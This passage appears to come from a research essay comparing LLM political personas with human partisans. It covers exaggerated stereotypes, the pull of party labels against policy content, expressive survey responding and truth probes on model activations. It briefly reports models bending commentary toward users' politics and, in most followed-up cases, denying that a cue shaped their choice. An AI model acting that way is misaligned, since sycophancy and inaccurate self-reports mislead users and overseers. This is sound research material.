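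The models also make different kinds of errors than people do. People especially underestimate conservatives' concern about harm. None of the four models for which Jeoung and colleagues report separate figures noticeably exaggerated the partisan difference on harm (γ between −0.55 and 0.06). GPT-4 strongly exaggerated Republicans' loyalty (2.14) and respect for authority (1.25), but it portrayed them as more like Democrats on harm and fairness than they are.

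All six models date from 2023 and 2024, but exaggeration persists in newer ones. Bang and colleagues found inflated party gaps in 2026 models, corresponding to a γ of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

### Whether warnings help

Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways to reduce stereotyping. They warned the model that people tend to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are, asked it to give reasons, or repeated its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision. They measured the results with κ. To calculate it, they found the answer that most distinguished the model's Republicans from its Democrats, divided its frequency for Republicans by its frequency for Democrats, and then divided by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. If a model places Republicans at point 6 in 80% of its runs and Democrats at point 6 in 4%, and 40% of real Republicans choose point 6, then κ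 is (0.80/0.04)/0.40, or 50.

On the election questions, GPT-4's κ was 115 with no remedy, 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 after a revision. The figure for real respondents was 18. The other three older models also improved with every remedy. The two newest, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5, already had κ values below the human figure and improved little. The warning made Llama 3 8B worse, raising its κ from 11 to 17.

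κ can fall without a model's beliefs becoming more accurate, because κ is also high when a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is right. On the scale from liberal to conservative, Llama 2 put Republicans at 5 in every run, almost exactly where real Republicans put themselves (5.11), but its κ was 84. The warning cut this to 24, although Llama 2 had not exaggerated Republicans' position. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from more varied answers. Reporting γ with and without the warnings would show whether the average positions moved closer to the truth.

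### Personas on the moral questionnaire

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, gave personas to four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna. In one condition, they told the models to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology. In another, they gave the models a short biography of someone with traits typical of one side, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

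Their published results allow the test to be run directly, because the models rated statements from the same questionnaire that Graham and colleagues used. The table gives the conservative average minus the liberal average on each foundation. The human figures use only the agreement half of the questionnaire.

| | Real partisans | Imagined partisans | Personas with a label | Personas with a biography |
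|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | −1.00 | 0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.47 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Authority | 1.20 | 2.04 | 1.55 | 2.74 |
| Purity | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 2.57 |

Whether the personas were closer to real or imagined partisans depended on the prompt. Measured as a straight-line distance over the five foundations, personas with only a label were closer to real partisans (0.98) than to imagined ones (1.72). Personas with biographies were closer to imagined partisans (1.50) than to real ones (2.27), so only they resembled human role-play. The gap between liberal and conservative personas with biographies was larger than the gap between imagined partisans on all three binding foundations.

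Care and fairness fit neither pattern. People playing partisans roughly double the real difference, but the labelled personas nearly eliminate it because the conservative personas scored high on everything. With only a label, they scored 0.80 points above real conservatives on care and 0.63 above them on fairness.

This could happen because a model trained to be kind and fair stays somewhat kind and fair whatever character it plays. But the models without personas also agreed with statements on all five foundations more than real liberals or conservatives did, so they may just tend to agree with any questionnaire statement. Reversing the wording of some statements would help distinguish this tendency from a real concern for harm.

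The human answers are from before 2010, and real partisans may have moved further apart since then, which would make the biographical personas less exaggerated than they appear. The results also pool four quite different models.

*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025), a similar study of open-weight models, found that liberal personas differed from real liberals by an average of 0.665, while conservative personas differed from real conservatives by 0.972. Münker interprets this as a left-leaning bias. However, the people in Graham and colleagues' study also made most of their errors about conservatives, so the imbalance could come from learned stereotypes.

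### Personas and guesses on the same questions

The most direct comparison so far is about the environment, not morality. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American partisans and GPT-4o with a party persona the same six questions about green consumption. The partisans answered for themselves and also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer.

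Real Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental concern. The Republican persona scored 3.08, which is 0.61 standard deviations too low, while Democrats' guesses of the Republican average were 1.49 standard deviations too low. The persona was therefore a caricature, but a milder one than Democrats imagined. After talking to the persona for ten minutes, Democrats guessed more accurately.

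The Democratic persona was less accurate than Republicans were when they guessed Democrats' views. It scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. That is an error of 0.56 standard deviations, compared with only 0.24 for Republicans' guesses. The gap between the two personas was 1.49 points, three and a half times the real gap of 0.42. A general left-wing bias can't explain this result, because it would have made the Republican persona too green, and both personas erred towards the extreme.

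Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, suggest why personas might resemble an outsider's impression of a group. Writers rarely state their own identity, so when a text explicitly mentions a group, an outsider may well have written it. In a study with 3,200 participants, Wang and colleagues compared personas' written answers with those of group members and with outsiders' imitations. When asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border.

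On questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the personas of White people were closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, and those of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24, but many other groups showed no consistent pattern. The study used models from 2023 and did not test political groups. Political writers may be more likely than most to say which side they are on, but their own accounts could still teach a model a caricature, because people also exaggerate the values of their own side.

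### Political personas and blame

Exaggeration on a questionnaire does not necessarily carry over to judgments of particular cases. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, 500 personas judged 131 everyday conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The personas rated who deserved more blame on a scale from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the other people involved). The team had chosen conflicts that divided human judges evenly, so the human average was 3.

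Politics and personality had the strongest effects of the six traits in each persona. Personas on the libertarian left blamed the author least, and those on the authoritarian right blamed the author most. In three of the four models, though, every political group averaged below 3, meaning it tended to blame the author, as did GPT-4o with no persona (2.86). The political label changed how much blame these models assigned but not whom they blamed, which is a weaker effect than the reversal on social status in the driverless-car study. The fourth model, Qwen3-235B, did not tend to blame authors.

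Because the team drew all six traits at random, differences in the personas' age, gender or nationality are unlikely to explain the political effect. The labels are a bigger problem, because telling a model that its character is "authoritarian" comes close to telling it to be strict. Harsher judgments may therefore follow from the meaning of the word rather than from anything the model knows about right-wing people. The study also has no answers from real partisans on these conflicts, so it can't show whether the personas were exaggerated.

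When personas disagreed, the team then had them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones agreed less often and took longer. A person who holds out in an argument may be committed to a position, but a persona described as authoritarian may hold out because stubbornness is part of the character.

### Poor knowledge or no commitment

A model could exaggerate partisans' views because it is badly informed about them. People with sincere political views are badly informed too, like the conservatives in Graham and colleagues' study, who had moral views of their own and still misjudged the typical conservative. So exaggerated answers can't show that a respondent has no commitments.

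Errors in a persona's answers can be evidence of where the answers came from. Conservatives reporting their own views don't need to estimate what conservatives think, so errors in such estimates don't affect their answers. If a persona's answers contain those errors, the model is probably relying on an estimate of the group. A model can be poorly informed and playing a role at the same time, so the objection that it is poorly informed doesn't count against role adoption.

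The objection is stronger against using the amount of exaggeration to measure commitment. A better-informed model would exaggerate less without being any more committed. The amount also depends on how much the prompt includes, since *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that full partisan personas were more polarized than people and that removing partisan statements made them less polarized.

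Models' moral estimates seem to be worse where the models have less text to learn from. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study, co-authored by Graham, that asked models to estimate the average person's moral values in 48 countries and compared the results with the answers of 90,802 people. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, and the models' estimates were generally too high for Western countries and too low for others. A shortage of text is less likely to explain mistakes about American partisans, because people write about them constantly. But much of that writing may be exaggerated, and more of it wouldn't correct the mistakes.

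Researchers could separate poor knowledge from deliberate exaggeration by asking the same model to estimate how the average Republican answers the health insurance question, and then to answer it as a Republican. If the model estimated 5 but answered 7 in character, the exaggeration would be deliberate. If it gave 7 both times, the error would come from poor knowledge. Jeoung and colleagues asked only for estimates, and the persona studies asked only for answers in character, so their results can't distinguish exaggeration from poor knowledge.

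## Party labels against the content of a choice

A conservative persona that favours welfare cuts might be judging the policy or just following its party label. An ordinary questionnaire can't be used to distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers only when a party backs something it would normally oppose. Researchers have often tested people this way, and many side with the party, so following a label doesn't distinguish a model from a voter. It is more useful to compare how much of their original opinion models and voters keep when the label is reversed.

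### Welfare plans with the wrong party's backing

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave strongly partisan students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition, for up to eight years. The harsh version paid $250 a month and stopped for good after 18 months. No real American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. According to the report, either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

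The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh plan, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous plan, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh plan, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

The party's position moved liberals by 2.3 points and conservatives by 2.8, averaged over the two plans. The plan's content moved each group by only about 0.3 points, and conservatives unexpectedly moved towards the generous plan.

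The plan's content had some influence that those averages don't show. When the opposing party backed the plan, liberals preferred the generous version by 1.20 points and conservatives preferred the harsh one by 0.62, as expected. When their own party backed it, both preferences reversed. Cohen suggests that a party may be more persuasive when it takes an unexpected position. With about nine students in each cell, the individual gaps are imprecise, but the students seem to have noticed that their party's position was unusual and supported it anyway.

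A second study, of 54 liberals, added versions of the report that mentioned no party. Students who saw these versions preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31. When Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one, students preferred the harsh plan, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew more about welfare switched just as much. In a third study, conservatives who saw both plans side by side also switched to the plan their party backed. They remembered about as many details of the plans as students who saw no party positions, so careless reading doesn't explain the result.

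Cohen concludes that students who knew their party's position gave no weight to the policy itself. The second study can't establish that, because it left out the two combinations in which each party takes its usual side. The content could have kept its full influence and been outweighed by the party effect. A 1.44-point preference for the generous plan and an opposing party effect of 3.24 points would produce exactly the reversal Cohen found. The first study included every combination, so it is better evidence that content lost influence.

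The party's position also came with quotations from politicians, which contained arguments. In a follow-up without the quotations, liberals rated the generous plan 5.20 when they saw no party position and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it. That drop of 1.13 points is smaller than the 1.55-point drop in the second study, so the arguments may have caused some of the earlier drop, but the party label alone probably caused most of it.

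In a fourth study, liberals wrote signed editorials about a job-training programme, believing that a policy institute would use them. Among those who saw no party position, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who read that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. Some partisan survey answers are insincere, but that is a less likely explanation here. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme also mentioned things like menial work more often when describing it, so the label had changed what they thought the policy was.

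They were mostly unaware of this. In the first study, students rated the influence of what a typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25 out of 7, well below the 5.71 they gave the details of the plan.

### Leaders who take both sides

Cohen had to invent party positions, but the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could use real ones in a 2019 study because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times. They told some survey respondents that Trump supported the liberal side of an issue, others that he supported the conservative side, and others nothing about his views. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held. Those most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives.

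That last group makes it hard to say what a good conservative persona would do. If many self-described conservatives accept a liberal policy because Trump supports it, a persona that always sticks to conservative doctrine imitates them poorly, since it would look more committed to that doctrine than they are.

In the 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz found a similar pattern in real campaigns, using surveys that interviewed the same voters before and after an issue became prominent. Voters mostly kept their candidate and adopted that candidate's view. If they chose candidates for their policies, they should instead have moved towards the candidate who already shared their view. For example, when investing Social Security money in the stock market became an issue in the 2000 presidential race, supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore tended to adopt their own candidate's position.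 Some could still have chosen that candidate earlier because of other policies.

### What content still does

Content had a larger effect in other experiments. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock published two in which people received a reasonable amount of information about a policy. That information affected their attitudes at least as much as party leaders' positions did.

In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Hearing that Trump or Joe Biden opposed a message's position moved his supporters' opinions, often by more than the message did. But the messages were about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. People seemed to treat the message and the cue as separate pieces of information and add them together. If Cohen's students did the same, their view of the welfare plan still affected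 their judgment, but their party's position affected it more.

Learning what a policy does can weaken the influence of party positions. In an experiment described by LSE (2019), Democrats would support either sales or income taxes if their party did, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people. Party positions also had less influence on policies whose ideological direction was obvious.

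Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the effects of policy information and effortful thinking separately. In two large experiments, information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking did not. This fits Cohen's results, in which careful readers still followed their party.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) points out that the effect of information has two possible explanations. People may use policy details to judge the policy, or to work out which position suits their group. A Democrat who turns against a sales tax after learning that it is regressive may care about the poor, or may have realized that Democrats are expected to oppose it.

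People do resist party cues on some issues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed the same people twice and found that cues were less likely to change their positions on issues they considered important. The difference was greatest when the cue went against the party's usual ideology. These people come closer to commitment than Cohen's students did. But Cohen had picked students who felt strongly about welfare, so strong feelings evidently aren't always enough to resist a cue.

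### A crossed test for personas

Language models can be tested in the same way. The prompt would combine a political label, values that match or conflict with it, and a party position that is either the party's usual one or the opposite. The table shows how four simple kinds of model would answer if asked whether to cut or expand a welfare programme. Where the prompt leaves out the values or the party's position, the answers in the table are based on the usual ones.

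| Persona and party position | Standing progressive leaning | Follows the label | Follows the stated values | Follows the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Expand | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Conservative who wants more generous welfare | Expand | Cut | Expand | Cut |
| Conservative who wants less generous welfare; Republicans back expansion | Expand | Cut | Cut | Expand |
| Progressive who wants less generous welfare | Expand | Expand | Cut | Expand |
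| Progressive who wants more generous welfare; Democrats back cuts | Expand | Expand | Expand | Cut |

Real models would probably mix these patterns, so researchers would need a measure of how much the label still counts when the values oppose it:

label influence left = gap between the two labels with conflicting values / gap between the two labels alone

Suppose that, with labels alone, the conservative persona chooses cuts 90% of the time and the progressive one 10%, a gap of 80 points. When the values conflict with the labels, the conservative persona chooses cuts 30% of the time and the progressive one 70%, a gap of −40 points. The ratio of the second gap to the first is −0.5. A model that ignored the values would score 1, and one that let them override the label completely would score −1. A score of −0.5 therefore means that the values affect the choice more than the label does, but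 the label still has some effect.

Cohen's results provide a human comparison for the reverse case, in which a party cue opposes a policy preference. The ratio of the preference under conflicting cues to the preference with no cue is −1.25 for the liberals in the second study and −0.84 for the conservatives in the third. A persona that scored −1 when its party switched sides would behave much like those students.

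The test could also use the driverless-car dilemmas, in which GPT-4o's progressive persona favoured people of low social status. Researchers could describe a progressive who thinks cars should protect doctors and executives first, and see whether the persona still spares a homeless person. The parties have no known position on this, so researchers could assign either view to either party without contradicting anything the model has learned.

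A high or low ratio wouldn't show whether the model has an ideology, because the stated values are part of the prompt too. A model that follows the values instead of the label may just be playing a more detailed character. A persistent ideology would show in answers that barely change across the rows. It might also show if stated values moved a conservative persona to the left more easily than they moved a progressive persona to the right, but the model's inaccurate picture of conservatives could produce the same difference.

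*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test has to push a model in both directions. The team asked models which of two groups of people to save, with a short cue favouring one group, a matching cue favouring the other, or no cue. The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the team repeated the question. In 44% of the cases where a model had shown no clear preference without a cue, the cues moved it more easily one way than the other. An even split without a persona is therefore weak evidence that a model has no leaning. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns about its own neutral persona.

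Of the statistically significant effects on the choice of whom to save, 17.7% went against the cue. The cue still changed the model's answers in these cases, so they don't show resistance to it. A crossed test should therefore count a model as resisting a cue only when its answers stay close to those it gives without the cue.

Asking the model what influenced it wouldn't help much. In 78% of the backfires that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model identified the cue correctly but denied that it had affected the choice. The students in Cohen's study also denied that their party had influenced them.

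### Personas with untypical opinions

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) ran an early version of the label-against-values comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They used opinion surveys to build personas whose stated view was either common or unusual for their group, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Many people hold such mixed views. In one survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

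Seven models from 2023 wrote statements that each persona would agree with, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. When the persona had a stated view but no political label, 91.6% of statements supported that view. Adding a matching label barely changed the rate (92.5%). Adding a conflicting label lowered it by about 16 points, to 75.9%, so the models still usually followed the stated view over the label.

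In conflicting political cases, GPT-3.5 supported the stated view 83.5% of the time, and the weakest model only 63.8%. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would be a modest achievement, because the prompt stated the view the model had to express. That score wouldn't show that the persona's unusual view carried over to related issues, and in Bang and colleagues' experiment such views didn't carry over.

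Liu and colleagues also asked the models the original survey questions without personas. If a model's own leaning shaped its role-play, it should have been easier to steer towards the side it already favoured. This was true only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The result suggests that a model's leaning on an issue, at least as measured by a multiple-choice question, has little to do with how well it plays someone on either side. However, the models trained on human feedback improved more at expressing liberal views than conservative ones, so training may have left some imbalance.

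### Removing partisan statements one layer at a time

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos built personas from people who answered the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, then took away the party label in stages. They first removed the lists of people and groups the persona loved or hated, then its party, then its 2020 vote. Every version kept the persona's demographics, interests, most important political problems and position from liberal to conservative.

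The personas answered questions about the two parties and then acted as users of a simulated social network. The table gives the main results for GPT-4o mini. The team found a similar pattern in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

| Statements removed | Gap in warmth towards the two parties | Good and bad traits assigned to each party | Links between parties on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
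| None | 15 points wider than in the survey | Own party almost all good, other party almost all bad | Virtually none |
| Loves and hates | About the same as in the survey | No change | No change |
| Loves and hates, party | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | Largest increase; Republicans near a real-world rate |
| Loves and hates, party, 2020 vote | Narrower still, but not zero | Still somewhat one-sided | Democrats also near that rate |

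In the real-world data, 21.5% of links among American state legislators on Twitter crossed party lines. This is only a rough benchmark, because legislators are not typical users.

Each kind of statement mainly affected the answers closest to it. Removing "You hate Donald Trump" reduced coldness towards the other party but left the persona just as convinced that the other party's members were selfish and mean. That belief weakened only when the party label was removed. It would be odd for a person to stop hating the other side's politicians and still think just as badly of its voters, but a model that treats each line of the prompt as a separate instruction could easily do so.

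Some of the extra hostility may come from how the team wrote the personas. Survey respondents rated parties and groups from 0 to 100, and the team described anyone who gave a rating of 10 or less as someone who "hates" that party or group. The model then had to turn the word back into a number, which could easily be more extreme than the original. This might explain why removing those statements was enough to bring the warmth gap down to the survey's level.

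Removing the explicit partisan statements from the personas eliminated most of the partisanship, as role adoption predicts. The personas still had an ideological label such as "slightly liberal", so the hostility that remained isn't evidence of a standing ideology. The questions were also about feelings towards parties, and positions on taxes or abortion might have persisted more.

The team also gave the personas an unrelated preference, telling half that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. This didn't reduce political division at all, although the personas divided more over soccer as the political statements disappeared.

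### Whether a persona resists the person it is talking to

Commitment should also make a persona harder to sway. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 450 political dilemmas covering the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each dilemma, they wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides, such as a minimum-wage rise that raised earnings but made some small businesses move away, and the model commented on it. Three models, two of which were also being tested, scored each comment from −10 (extremely left-leaning) to +10 (extremely right-leaning).

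The team varied the information about the user in each prompt. Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some gave the user's opinion, and others included both or neither. In a further experiment, the team also assigned political personas to five of the 13 models.

In the five models with personas, the persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in where the comments fell from left to right, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved them. The persona set the starting point, and the user then moved the comments by about the same amount whichever persona the model had. If a conservative persona starts at +4 and a progressive one at −4, a progressive user who moves both by 3 points leaves them at +1 and −7. The conservative persona is still further right only because it started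 there.

This looks more like role adoption than commitment, but people can combine influences in a similar way. In the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, arguments and leaders' positions also had separate effects, so adding up cues doesn't distinguish a persona from a real partisan.

Another weakness of the 1.3% figure is that it reflects the size of a shift but not its direction. A conservative persona that moved 1 point towards progressive opinions and 3 points towards conservative ones would have an average shift of 2, as would a persona that moved 2 points towards each. Only the first would be resisting its opponents, but the variance figures alone don't distinguish the two.

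Without personas, some models responded more to the user's political identity and others more to the user's opinion. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning users who gave no opinion. They differed by 5.2 points between users who gave a right-leaning or a left-leaning opinion but no identity, and in the unexpected direction, with the model leaning left after right-leaning opinions and right after left-leaning ones. Llama 3.3 70B responded more to opinion, with a difference of 10.3 points for opinion and 4.6 for identity. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76).

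When identity and opinion conflicted, some models followed the identity. When a user belonged to a group called "Committed Conservatives" but expressed a left-leaning opinion, both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved nearly 7 points to the right. This is the clearest case of models following a label over a stated opinion, but it depends on GPT-4.1 having written a convincing left-leaning opinion in a conservative's voice. In one published example, a left-wing user's supposedly right-leaning opinion ends with a request for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". If other opinions have the same flaw, some of them may have matched the user's identity instead of conflicting with it.

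The instructions probably contributed too, because telling the model to write analysis "for a user whose background is provided below" encourages it to adapt its comments to the user. The scoring models' ratings correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.63 on 100 responses from the condition that gave both identity and opinion), so the exact sizes of these shifts are less certain than their general direction.

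### Motivated reasoning with and without a persona

Partisans may follow their party because they want its position to be right. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means judging information to reach a conclusion one already wants. Earlier studies found something similar in language models given personas that had either a political affiliation or an occupation and a goal.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, looked for motivated reasoning in models without personas and didn't find it. They repeated four political experiments on ten models. The original experiments involved 8,558 people. In one, people read about an energy law and which party supported it. Those who expected that they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more. In the others, researchers varied factors such as how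 divided the parties were and how strong the arguments were.

Pate and colleagues checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same in models, using a rank correlation, which compares the order of the conditions. The averages for individual models ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and the highest was based on a single experiment. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.53 on the energy law but −0.26 on an experiment about oil drilling and immigration. Because of refusals, only three of the ten models had enough answers to count in all four experiments.

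A model with no persona has no party affiliation, so an instruction to justify its affiliation does not apply. If motivated reasoning appears when a political persona is present and disappears without one, it is probably part of the persona. Pate and colleagues similarly conclude that any motivations in models may depend heavily on their personas.

The evidence for that contrast isn't very strong. The persona studies used different tasks, so the persona may not explain the different results. Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic personas in an experiment about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and still found no human-like pattern. Party cues may affect a persona only if it has an explicit party, or models may be poor at imitating this kind of reasoning. Running the energy-law experiment on the same models with a Democratic persona, a Republican persona and no persona would help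 to separate those explanations.

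## Whether the answer is believed

A partisan who tells a pollster that the economy did badly under the other side's president may know that it didn't. Political scientists call this expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer to show support for one's side without believing it. The usual way to detect it is to pay people for correct answers and see whether their answers change. A language model has no use for money, so researchers have had to find other tests, such as looking inside the model for signs that it treats a statement as true.

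### Paying people to be right

Between 1980 and 1988, unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The other Democrats may have been mistaken, or may not have wanted to give Reagan the credit.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to separate these explanations with two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008. Each included five factual questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Randomly chosen respondents earned one or two dollars for each correct answer. In 2008, another group instead saw an on-screen message saying that accurate answers were really important.

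The team measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction. Across both surveys, 39.6% of answers from partisans with no incentive were flattering errors and 28.1% were unflattering ones, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports similar experiments. In one of them, people could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know. The paper gives the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers as a percentage of the answer scale, so the table is more useful for comparing conditions within a study than for comparing one study with another.

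| | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | Paid if correct | Paid if correct or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | 12.9 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | – |
| Bullock and colleagues, first study | 11.8 | No significant change | 5.3 | – |
| Bullock and colleagues, second study | 14.5 | – | 5.8 | 2.8 |

Paying people a few dollars removed between a third and two thirds of the partisan difference, but this doesn't mean they had been lying to that extent. In the 2008 survey, the appeal for accuracy cut flattering errors by 3.4 points and raised unflattering errors by 3.2, while correct answers rose by only 0.2. People who had been hiding the right answer would have given it. Most of those who changed their answers seem not to have known the right one, and to have guessed in their party's favour until they were asked to be accurate.

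Payment raised correct answers by 4.2 points over the two surveys, so some partisans knew or could work out more than they had been saying. The partisans who knew most about politics were the most biased without an incentive, and incentives changed their answers the most.

In the second study by Bullock and colleagues, people who could earn money by saying "don't know" did so about half the time, and the team scored those answers at the neutral point of the scale. If half of all answers move to that point, where the parties cannot differ, and the rest stay the same, a gap of 5.8 falls to 2.9, almost exactly the 2.8 in the table. This suggests that the extra drop came more from people not knowing the answers than from people hiding what they believed.

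Malka and Adelman point out in *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of 12 articles, that the questions also avoided the subjects on which partisans disagree most. They describe later experiments by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar on disputed subjects such as climate change and illegal voting, where the partisan gaps were mostly between 30 and 50 points. Payment reduced those gaps by about a third, but it did not reduce the gaps on questions about COVID-19. Even a mild reminder of politics can weaken the effect of payment. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in their questions, incentives had about half as much effect, and the remaining effect could have been due to chance.

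### The inauguration photographs and the rumours

Another approach is to ask a question that nobody could honestly get wrong. In January 2017, Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 American adults (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). They showed half of them a photograph of each crowd, without saying which was which, and asked which had more people in it.

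Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photograph with the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters. The other half of the sample had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. People could make an honest mistake on that question, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, along with 21% of nonvoters and 8% of Clinton voters.

If we take the nonvoters' 3% as the rate of careless answers, about 12% of Trump voters denied what they could see. Ross and Levy repeated the experiment for a 2023 article and found a smaller effect, according to a replication record for the journal version, *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). The result shows that expressive responding exists, but it doesn't give a rate for other questions, because few political claims are as easy to check as the size of a crowd in a photograph, and because 85% of Trump voters answered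 correctly even though the correct answer reflected badly on their side.

Insincerity seems to be rarer when people are asked about rumours. *Telling the truth about believing the lies?* (Berinsky, 2017) reports several experiments designed to discourage expressive answers about whether Obama is a Muslim (asked of Republicans) and whether people in the federal government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance (asked of Democrats). None of the treatments made much difference, and Berinsky concludes that most people who endorse these rumours believe them. The treatments may instead have been too weak to make insincere people honest, but several different ones failed, so sincere belief is the more likely explanation.

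All of this evidence concerns facts. For attitudes, such as whether to cut welfare, Malka and Adelman find no convincing evidence that partisans misreport their views. They also argue that partisans often swap one fact for another to support a loyalty that doesn't change. In one experiment they describe, partisans accepted unwelcome news about the economy and then decided that the president wasn't responsible for it. Similarly, a Trump voter who picks the wrong photograph is insincere about the crowd but probably does support Trump. So if a model in a conservative persona doesn't believe the facts it recites, that alone can't show that it lacks a conservative commitment.

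### Substitutes for payment

Payment works on people because they want the money more than they want to cheer for their side. A model gains nothing from a dollar, so offering it one might change its answers only in the way that any other text in the prompt might.

The appeal for accuracy looks easier to copy, since it worked about as well as money in one of the experiments and needs only words. But after a persona prompt, a model could take "Answer as accurately as you can" to mean either that it should give the true answer or that it should imitate a conservative accurately. Kim and colleagues' driverless-car prompt makes the second reading more likely because it told models to mirror the persona closely.

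A researcher can instead remove the persona and repeat the question, but that can't show how the model represented the claim while the role was active. Challenging the answer is a stronger test, because someone who believes a claim should defend it when another person expresses doubt. The researcher can also ask a question whose answer depends on the claim. A person who believes a bridge is unsafe won't plan a route across it, but a model that has only recited a claim may not use it in later reasoning.

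The remaining substitute, which has no human counterpart in these surveys, is to record a model's activations and look for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers feed the model many statements that they know to be true or false, such as basic facts of geography, and record the activations at the last word of each. They then fit a weight to every number in the list. For a statement with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, the probe's score is

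s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and the estimated probability that the statement is true is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If there were only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant b of −0.5, the score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5, or 1.5, and the probability 0.82. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. The weights together define a direction in the space of activations, and statements further along it look more like the true examples.

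Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that a direction like this exists in large language models and that probes for it work on kinds of statements they were not trained on. Other researchers made a model's answers more truthful by pushing its activations along such a direction, which suggests that the model uses the information when it writes.

Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so researchers rescale them:

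calibrated score = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false statement then scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If false statements average −3 and true ones +5, a statement with a raw score of −1 has a calibrated score of 2/8, or 0.25.

### Fifteen historical characters

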